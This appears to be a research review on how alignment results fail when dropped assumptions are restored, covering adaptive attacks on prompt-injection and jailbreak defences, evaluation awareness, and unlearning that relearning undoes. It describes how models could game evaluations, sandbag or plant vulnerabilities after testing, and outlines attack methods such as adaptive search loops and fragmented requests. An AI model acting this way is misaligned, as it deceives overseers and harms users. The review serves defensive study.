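# Which dropped assumptions most often overturn published alignment results when they are restored

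## What it means for a restored assumption to overturn a result

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to notice when they don't. Much of it is experimental. Researchers propose a method, such as one for detecting when a model is lying or for removing its dangerous knowledge, test it on an existing model and publish how well it worked.

An alignment experiment is almost always easier than the problem it studies. In the experiment, nobody tries to break the method, the overseer (a person or another model) is about as capable as the model it oversees, the model doesn't act on a suspicion that it is being tested, and later inputs resemble the test inputs. A restored assumption is a difficulty that belongs to the original problem, was left out of the published experiment, and is put back in a later test. For example, an experiment in which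 nobody attacks the method has dropped the assumption that attackers exist. Some findings hold when the difficulty is put back, and others are overturned. Nobody seems to have compiled a census of such re-tests, so any view about which assumption overturns the most results has to rest on individual cases, and researchers may tend to re-test results they already doubt.

### Why experiments simplify

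All scientists simplify, but alignment researchers have less choice about it than most. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (adamShimi, 2022) lists six assumptions that other fields rely on and that alignment cannot take for granted. One is that researchers have direct access to what they study. The systems that most worried alignment researchers did not exist yet, so they had to study stand-ins. Another is that researchers can iterate. The Apollo engineers could keep testing engines and metal sheets until they stopped breaking, but a failed attempt to control a powerful enough AI might not leave room for a second try. A third is that researchers can study a phenomenon in isolation. This assumption can fail in computer security, where a side-channel attack can exploit something that the formal description of the system left out, such as a chip's power consumption.

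Simplifying is not in itself a mistake. Most guarantees in cryptography assume an attacker with limited computing power, and cryptographers state that limit. adamShimi objects when people pick a limit because it makes the problem solvable and then forget that it was a choice.

A result is a claim plus the conditions under which it was shown. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to harm rates, the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer. A harm rate depends on the model, the way the testers elicit answers, the scoring rule, the threat model (what the attacker wants and can do) and the sampling. A change in any of the last four can alter the rate even if the model stays the same. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose examples come from automated driving, likewise attributes the usual failure to measurement that does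 not preserve the assumptions connecting an observation to a claim, rather than to a lack of data.

Methodologists distinguish internal validity, which is whether a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, from external validity, which is whether that ability carries over to the setting where people will use the system. Restoring an assumption mostly tests external validity, though *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that the boundary between the two depends on how one frames the evaluation.

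In 2023, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made an early version of this argument about model evaluations. For each kind of evaluation, he asked what one would have to believe before trusting it. In the simplest kind, evaluators ask the model questions and read its answers. The results are trustworthy only if the model isn't gaming the evaluation, because a model that recognizes the test can tailor its answers to it. Hubinger thought hiding the test would not work against advanced models. A cautious model could behave well until it saw something the evaluators cannot produce, such as the factors of some enormous number, which it could check by multiplying.

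Testers can do better by first training the model on the task they want to measure. If they use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, deliberate failure becomes hard to keep up. The model can then keep failing only by "exploration hacking", which means never trying the successful action, so that training has nothing to reward. Training on ready-made examples from the same pool as the test questions prevents this too. The test then fails only if the model can steer how training changes it ("gradient hacking"), which Hubinger expected to be very difficult.

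Both kinds of training measure what a model *can* do, not what it would choose to do, which is the alignment question. To answer that, Hubinger was left with the simple test and its shaky assumption, or with evaluations based on understanding the model's internals, for which the post has question marks in place of a key assumption. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the work differently, into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, but it also explains the limits of each.

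### Four assumptions

Adversarial optimization is a search that selects inputs, weights or behaviour *because* they defeat the method. A person or program can run the search, or it can arise from a training process that happens to reward the model for getting past a detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the particular defence and designs the attack around it.

Under distribution shift, the data change, but nobody chooses the new data for being hard for the method. For example, users might write in a different language, or the tasks might get longer. The new data may still be much harder for the method.

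When a model is situationally aware, its behaviour depends on what it thinks its circumstances are. Under the definition in *Taken out of context* (2023), such a model has to know what kind of thing it is and be able to tell training, testing and deployment apart. Situational awareness comes in degrees, and researchers can test for it through behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns against confusing it with awareness in the philosophical sense. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that concerns whether the model is being tested.

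Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use a toy model in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* to show how much can depend on this assumption. A company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it catches no insecure code, uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would rather write insecure code. Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code on 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. It would pass every test with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, so a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

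If the assistant can recognize tests, it behaves well in all 1,000 and then does what it wants, so the company learns nothing about its aims from the same clean record. The intermediate case is more encouraging. If the assistant plans ahead but cannot tell tests from real work, and gains nothing from behaving well once in use, its best plan is to misbehave in about one of every 1,000 tasks. It then has roughly a 37% chance of getting through testing, after which it plants about ten vulnerabilities on average. More tests would help in this case, but they may not if real work sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, because the assistant can wait for that sign.

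A capability gap makes the model stronger relative to its overseer, either because the model gets stronger or because the overseer gets weaker. In a version of this in the same toy model, Kovařík and colleagues give the assistant one more option, to "pretend", which means doing whatever harm the evaluator cannot distinguish from good work. A misaligned assistant then never has a reason to behave properly. The only change is in what the evaluator can see; the assistant still cannot tell tests from real work.

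### Sorting the borderline cases

The definitions overlap because an attack is also a shift in the data, and in one sense the worst shift available. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of work on adversarial robustness, says that if an attack searches a well-defined set of changes for the most damaging one, performance under any other change in the set will be at least as good. On that view, a single adversarial test would cover both assumptions.

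In practice the sets rarely match. The same review notes that the guarantee fails when the measure behind the attack doesn't match the changes that occur naturally. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that image classifiers' robustness to synthetic changes often behaves differently from their robustness to natural ones, although robustness to attacks did help in some situations. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) describes a conflict between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes, in which training against attacks changes how much a classifier relies on spurious features, the incidental details that accompany an object in the training photographs. Passing one test is weak evidence about the other, which is enough reason to count them separately.

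We classify each case by the one thing that the re-test changed. If attackers picked the new inputs by watching the method fail, the case counts as adversarial optimization, even if the inputs look natural. If the inputs changed for any other reason, the case counts as distribution shift.

Evaluation awareness is harder to classify, because a model that behaves differently in tests also creates a difference between test data and deployment data. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the middle of long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production use. This counts as distribution shift, because the whole setting changed. Hsu and Arnesen also kept the evaluation the same and changed only what they told the agent about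 it. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect statements of what the evaluation was testing moved success rates substantially, in opposite directions. This second comparison fits under situational awareness, though imperfectly, since a correct statement of the objective might also hint at the right answer.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides a cleaner case, because only one line of text changed between conditions. It reports an informal test of two Anthropic models in an environment built to tempt them into cheating. The added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it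 covers only one environment and one added line, which was picked as the most telling change from an earlier post.

Counting how often a model suspects a test does not show whether the suspicion changed the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an Anthropic audit in which 43% of transcripts from the model Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model's internals linked the suspicion to some choice it made. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices. Under the rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), researchers should test or control for awareness wherever it could affect the results, and reporting only its prevalence does neither.

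Some re-tests change two things at once, such as using a stronger model and also training it to beat the overseer. A failure in such a re-test is real, but it can't be attributed to either change alone.

### Reading the numbers

Attack success rate, one of three measures that recur in this literature, is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal, so 40 successes in 100 attempts give a rate of 0.40. The rate is easy to compute, but comparing two rates is hard. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its refusals) scores 0.65 and another scores 0.40. The first jailbreak is better only if both rates are valid measurements of comparable quantities. Counting successes differently can by itself produce such a gap. An attack that works one time in ten has a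 rate of 0.10 if each attempt counts separately, and about 0.65 if the attacker gets ten independent tries and needs only one to work.

A detector's false negative rate is the share of true cases it misses. If a model tells 50 lies and the detector flags 45 of them, the rate is 10%. Estimating the rate requires cases that someone has confirmed by other means. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked a monitor for cheating against examples they had found by hand. They treated their counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor could still miss some.

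AUROC measures how well a detector ranks positives above negatives. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two truthful answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and a truthful answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold above which the detector flags an answer as a lie. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches one of the two lies. If all four scores are halved, the AUROC is still 0.75, but the detector catches neither lie at the same threshold. A re-test that reports only AUROC can therefore miss a failure that would be serious in use.

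### The outcome scale

This report counts pairs, each made up of one published result and one dropped assumption. A paper with a single finding gives four pairs, one for each assumption, and each pair is marked separately. A pair is *untested* if nobody has restored the assumption for that result. Otherwise, the result *survived* (it holds as published) or was *narrowed* (it holds only under stated conditions), *weakened* (it holds with a smaller effect) or *overturned* (the claim fails).

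Whether a result survives, is weakened or is overturned depends on the original claim as well as the new number. Suppose restoring an assumption lowers a lie detector's catch rate from 90% to 70%. The claim that it beats chance survives, and the claim that it catches nine lies in ten is weakened. The claim that a company could rely on it alone may well be overturned.

"Survived" also requires a re-test large enough to have found a problem. If a re-test uses 520 prompts, the size of the common benchmark AdvBench, and none draws a harmful answer, Kaur's arithmetic shows that the odds of a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 rather than half that are multiplied by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. For a rate of 1 in 100 rather than half that, 458 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to cut the odds tenfold.

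### One detector, four re-tests

In an invented example, a language model sells used cars by chat under instructions that push it to close sales, and it sometimes lies. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to flag the lies. On 100 lies and 100 truthful answers, the probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and misses 8 lies. The researchers publish the claim that it catches more than nine in ten of the model's lies.

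Another team tests the same probe on the same model, but with chats about rental flats instead of cars. The probe misses 25 lies in 100. Nobody chose flats to fool the probe, so this is distribution shift, and it weakens the result.

An attacker then returns to the car sales example and repeatedly rewords the instructions, keeping whichever wording lowers the probe's score while the answers stay false. The probe now misses 94 lies in 100. The inputs changed here too, but the attacker selected them by their effect on the probe, so this result overturns the claim under adversarial optimization.

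The capability gap is harder to restore on its own, because asking harder questions would also shift the data. The original labellers had each car's full history when they marked answers as lies. A third team keeps the same chats but hires labellers without the histories, then trains a new probe on their labels. Checked against the histories, the new probe misses 9 in 100 lies about things the labellers could check for themselves, such as the asking price, and 70 in 100 lies about past accidents. The result now holds only for lies that the overseer can recognize.

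To restore situational awareness, a fourth team reruns the original probe on the same chats, with one added line telling the model that the conversation is part of an honesty test. The model now tells 60 lies instead of 100, and the probe misses 5 of them, about the same share as before, so the claim about the probe survives. If the model had told only three lies, there would have been too few to judge the probe by, and the pair would have stayed untested. The same re-test would be much more damaging to a paper that had used these chats to report how often the model lies, because the added line reduces that figure by two-fifths.

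## Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection under adaptive attack

Researchers who test a defence tend to leave out attackers who know about it and try something else when it blocks them.

Defences for language models mostly address two threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model's refusals, perhaps to learn how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in an email, review or web page that the model will read while working for the user. If the model follows them, it might send the user's private files to a stranger. Prompt injection mainly threatens agents, models that can act through tools such as an email account.

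Researchers usually test a defence either with a fixed set of attack prompts that worked on earlier models, or with a general-purpose search for new attacks that uses little computing power and isn't adapted to the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) starts with a non-adaptive test. The researchers built their attacks against Google's Gemini 2.0 with no defence in place, then ran the same attacks with each defence switched on. A low success rate in such a test means only that the defence stops attacks designed for a model without it.

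### Twelve defences re-tested

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

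The 12 defences were chosen to cover a wide range of techniques, so they are not a random sample. Three change the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four add a filter, a separate model that tries to detect attacks in the input or output. The other two rely on a secret. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to an injection.

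For each defence, the team used the attacks it expected to work best. The automated attacks all repeat the same steps: propose some inputs, score how close each came to success, then keep the promising ones and revise them. The team checked apparent successes by hand, because an attack can also fool an automated scorer.

Spotlighting is a prompt defence that marks untrusted text, for example with special symbols, so that the model can tell it apart and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching, another prompt defence, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the built-in fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections,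 the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96% under adaptive attack.

But the 1% is the most favourable figure available, because it comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues also tested the defences on two ordinary models, and those results better show what the defences contributed. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the share of its normal work the agent still completed.

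| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

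On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even with no defence, so any defence would have got a perfect score. The adaptive search was less successful on that model, and Spotlighting and PIGuard both seem to have meaningfully reduced its success. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would close the gap, but they did not test this. PIGuard also held up better than the other defences on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as much of its normal work.

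Comparisons across all 12 defences are less reliable, and Nasr and colleagues warn against them. The field has no common test, so Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's procedure. For one defence the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, while for another the attacker had to make it do a different task accurately. Scores of 98% on one test and 71% on another therefore don't show which defence is stronger. The results can still be used to count how many of the original claims failed, and nearly all of them did.

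The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants collectively beat all 40 challenges. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. The contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. The best single contestant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

In the same contest, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON on a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11.1% when MELON was off. These low rates are compatible with the contest's other results because they measure the share of submissions that worked, while the other results count the challenges that at least one person beat. The number of challenges beaten should matter more to a company whose product faces thousands of strangers.

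### Audits since 2018

Adaptive attacks had already broken defences for image classifiers. These defences were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had been presented at a leading machine learning conference as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. They broke six completely and one partly.

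Attackers usually find adversarial examples by computing the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error. Those seven defences made the gradient useless but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues got round this with fixes such as replacing the part of a defence that spoiled the gradient calculation with a smooth approximation.

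One of the nine defences, adversarial training, performed as its original paper claimed. It generates fresh attacks against the classifier throughout training and teaches the classifier to resist them. Even so, the classifier's accuracy on attacked images was only 47%.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers reported some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 defences that had been evaluated this way and broke all of them. They had fixed the list in advance and dropped none. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of a model with no defence. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten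 every defence, and they concluded that adapting attacks cannot be automated. A report that a defence "withstood adaptive attacks" is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless readers know how hard its developers tried to break it.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences and pushed attack success above 50% against every one. On an agent built on Vicuna-7B, a small and now old model, injections worked 56% of the time with no defence, and one defence had reduced that to 12% before the attacks were adapted to it. The attackers had full access to the models and the defences. They faced only one defence at a time, so the study doesn't show how well a combination would work.

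The four audits ran 42 tests in total and broke the defence at least partly in 40 of them. This count slightly overstates the evidence because both 2025 audits tested sandwiching and a filter from the company Protect AI, and several researchers worked on more than one audit.

The audits also left out the defences most likely to survive. Athalye and colleagues omitted two that came with mathematical guarantees. Nasr and colleagues omitted "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injection cannot change that plan, so attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Still, the failure rate of 40 out of 42 describes defences that depend on a model recognizing or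 ignoring an attack, and it shouldn't be extended to defences that restrict what the agent can do.

### Why a fixed test set fails

The simplest explanation is that a defence can fit the attacks used to test it. Designers train or tune their defences on known attacks, then often test them on attacks of the same kind. In most of machine learning this would be a moderate problem, because later inputs usually resemble the training data enough for some of the benefit to carry over, but an attacker has every reason to choose inputs unlike that data.

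Scoring can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Many researchers use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a defence built on a filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge miss the same attacks. The paper also explains why language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Researchers could define an attack on an image as any change below a certain size and then search that set efficiently. Text has no such limit, and gradients help much less with the search, so people still find many of the best attacks by hand.

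Two experiments come close to isolating the effect of adaptation. Zhan and colleagues took attack strings optimized against an undefended agent and tested them on the same agent with a paraphrasing defence, which rewords outside text before the agent reads it. On an agent built on Llama 3 8B, 8% of the strings succeeded. When they ran a related search against the defended agent, 54% succeeded. The difference was smaller on the weaker Vicuna agent (53% and 79%), where paraphrasing had little effect even on the original strings.

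Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. They ran 945 contests across 21 scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each playing both attacker and defender. On the attacker's first turn, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. With up to 15 turns, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the contests stopped.

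Extra attempts alone do not explain the rise. In a follow-up on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave every attacker 15 attempts but let only some of them see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The attackers who could see this history won 13 of 36 contests, while the others won none of 36. The samples are small, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

They also replayed successful attacks, which worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two. A fixed test set is like the second case, because it consists of attacks that once beat some other model. The success rates here are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached, probably because the defenders were newer and the attackers weaker. The attackers had few turns and, because they were ordinary commercial models, sometimes refused to attack.

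### A defence that has partly held

The best-documented partial success is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output as it appears. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what to allow and what to block. The main goal was to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a domain.

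In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the first version of their company's classifiers further and found two kinds of weakness. An attacker could scatter a harmful request in pieces through innocent text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. In 695,000 queries, red-teamers (people hired or invited to attack a system) found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

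The second version checks each answer together with its question. A probe on the model's activations, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, and the system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. At the first version's rate per attempt, they would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. Even at that rate, if discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the result is encouraging but doesn't prove an improvement. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

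In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack on the classifiers. By then, according to the paper, they had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red teaming, with only one fully successful attack. The automated attack needed to know only whether each input had got through. With about 660,000 queries, costing about $330, it raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some basic prompting. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have counted as a universal jailbreak under its bug bounty rules. A similar attack also beat the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.

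*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a further test on three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology prompts. The same type of attack got past the latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time and degraded the models' performance by less than 5%. The small loss is worrying because two earlier attacks would have left an attacker with a much less capable model. When Cunningham and colleagues tried them on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% and 49%.

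The claim that these classifiers stop universal jailbreaks counts as "narrowed" on the outcome scale. It holds up well against people attacking by hand but fails against a skilled team that can run hundreds of thousands of queries without losing its accounts.

Anthropic still relies on classifiers and keeps changing them. It worked with the institute on countermeasures to the new attack. Willison (2026) noted that in June 2026 Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, and called the one that had triggered a US government response "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The next month, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked the technique behind the US export controls in over 99% of cases. That figure is for a known attack, so, like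 any fixed test result, it doesn't show how well the classifier would block attacks adapted to evade it.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The red-teaming results from January are for an older model behind different safeguards, so they don't show how well this one resists attack.

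### How much should the attacker be able to spend?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether the defences work at all, and because security researchers normally assume a well-resourced attacker who knows the system. Few real attackers have that much computing power, and one could argue that a defence succeeds if it makes attacks too computationally demanding for most of them. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can work this way, as much of cryptography does. But breaking a good cipher takes more computation than anyone has, so a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is not comparably secure.

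The argument hardly matters for most of the 12 defences, because the attacks on them needed few queries. On AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the search first succeeded was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. A patient person could send that many messages in an afternoon, although these medians exclude the scenarios where the search never succeeded.

A better objection is that the attackers knew too much. Against the filters, for example, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product would not normally reveal. Nasr and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helped against MELON. On a Llama model, the defence mostly failed even when the search had no information about it, with attacks succeeding 76% of the time, compared with 95% when the search had full knowledge.

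The objection is stronger for Constitutional Classifiers, which were originally meant to stop less skilled attackers, as the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges. Its attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute has broken every frontier system it has tested, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. That increase matters to anyone trying to deter amateurs. Rando and colleagues also mention the view that layers of imperfect protection might be secure enough in practice, although they are pessimistic about the field's progress.

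Robustness claims should state the attacker's budget, as in "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of human effort". Another team can check that claim and a customer can weigh it, which they can't do with "robust to jailbreaks" alone.

An attacker's budget also depends on what the defender does between attempts. The institute ran its attack from accounts exempt from bans, and it expects that an ordinary account would be closed after so many blocked queries. It recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across all their traffic, because improving a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may not be enough. Jain and colleagues found some evidence that memory helps, as the same attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. Attackers could spread their attempts over many accounts, so this kind of monitoring would also need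 to be tested against adaptive attacks.

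## Removing hazardous knowledge from a model

A filter protects a model only while the developer controls the computer that runs it. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who downloads them can leave out the filter or train the model further. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself, so that an attacker who gets past every filter finds nothing useful. The most common approach is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has or shows certain knowledge. Most papers that propose an unlearning method test the model right after unlearning, but not after someone has retrained, compressed or attacked it.

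### Forgetting one subject and keeping the rest

Researchers start with two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, such as biosecurity papers, and the retain set covers things the model should still know. They then train the model to make this sum as small as possible:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still handles the forget set as it did before unlearning. The retain loss is high when the model gets worse at the retain set, and λ sets the weight of this loss. With λ at zero, nothing would stop training from ruining the whole model.

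Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) sort 12 methods into three families. "Divergence-driven" methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from what they were. The simplest reverses ordinary training, and often goes so far that the model collapses. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gentler. If the model has become r times as likely to produce a passage as it was originally, NPO's loss for that passage is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. The loss shrinks towards zero as r does, so the push weakens once the model has mostly stopped producing the passage.

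"Representation misalignment" methods change the model's internal activations. The best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), penalizes the squared distance between a middle layer's activations on text about the forbidden subject and a fixed random vector, which turns those activations into something like noise. The third family, "rejection-based" methods, trains the model to answer questions on the subject with a refusal or "I don't know".

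To show that a method works, researchers usually report two multiple-choice scores. The first is from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The second is from MMLU, a general test with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. A successful method lowers the WMDP score to near 25% and leaves the MMLU score about the same. In a typical recent example, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a fall from 43.10% to 26.47% on the cybersecurity questions, while the MMLU score fell from 58.90% to 58.05%.

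### Twelve methods, several re-tests

Fan and colleagues at Michigan State University posted their study in October 2025 and revised it in 2026 for a conference in February 2027. The study is unusually useful because it puts the same 12 methods through several re-tests. The team applied each method to Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using biosecurity text as the forget set and general text as the retain set.

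They then altered or attacked the unlearned models in four ways. In relearning, they trained each model on the forget set again for 100 steps. In unrelated fine-tuning, they trained it for 250 steps to solve school mathematics problems, classify the sentiment of film reviews, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also searched for prompts that would bring out the knowledge, and they quantized some of the models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory.

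Relearning and the prompt search restore adversarial optimization, because the attacker chooses the training data or the prompts to defeat the unlearning. Ordinary users also fine-tune models on unrelated data and quantize them, but for their own reasons. These changes fit best under distribution shift, although here the model changes and the questions stay the same.

Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning both brought knowledge back. Relearning brought back more, even though it used 400 training examples and the unrelated fine-tuning used 8,000. The methods also ranked differently under the two kinds of training. Among methods without special protection, NPO and its relatives generally resisted relearning better than RMU and its relatives did, but RMU resisted unrelated fine-tuning better than NPO on the multiple-choice questions.

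The team repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and got these WMDP scores (in per cent):

| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36 | 32 |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics problems | 60 | 32 |
| After fine-tuning on film reviews | 53 | 36 |
| After fine-tuning on sentence pairs | 70 | 35 |
| After relearning | 69 | 79 |
| After quantization | 36 | 29 |

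Training on sentence pairs undid NPO's unlearning as much as relearning did. This is strong evidence that NPO had left the knowledge in place, because a model can't learn virology from judging whether one sentence follows from another. The claim that the method removed the knowledge fails both tests for NPO, while for RMU it survives unrelated fine-tuning but fails under relearning. A team that had tested only unrelated fine-tuning would have recommended RMU, and a team that had tested only relearning might have recommended NPO.

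On Llama, the prompt attacks produced results more like those of relearning than those of unrelated fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues think this is because prompt attacks and relearning both use material from the forbidden subject to look for the worst case. Rejection-based methods varied the most: ELM had almost no resistance to the prompts, while another method was hardly affected by them.

Some methods include extra training meant to make the forgetting last. In this benchmark, these additions helped against both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning, with one exception. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that one of them, sharpness-aware training, helped only in some settings. This training tries to find weights where small changes make little difference. The paper's own method reduced relearning on both biology and cybersecurity questions but did not stop it.

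### What multiple-choice scores hide

Fan and colleagues also changed how they scored the models. The same unlearned models answered the same kind of question in their own words, and a second model judged whether each response contained the correct answer. This doesn't restore a dropped assumption, because nobody attacked or altered the models.

On Llama, NPO and RMU looked equally successful by multiple choice, with WMDP scores of 28% and 27%. In free-form answers, the original model was right 70% of the time, the RMU model 16% and the NPO model 2%. Guessing rarely produces a correct free-form answer, so the RMU model had probably kept a fair amount of the knowledge that its multiple-choice score suggested was gone. The exact percentages depend on the judge, but three judges gave similar results.

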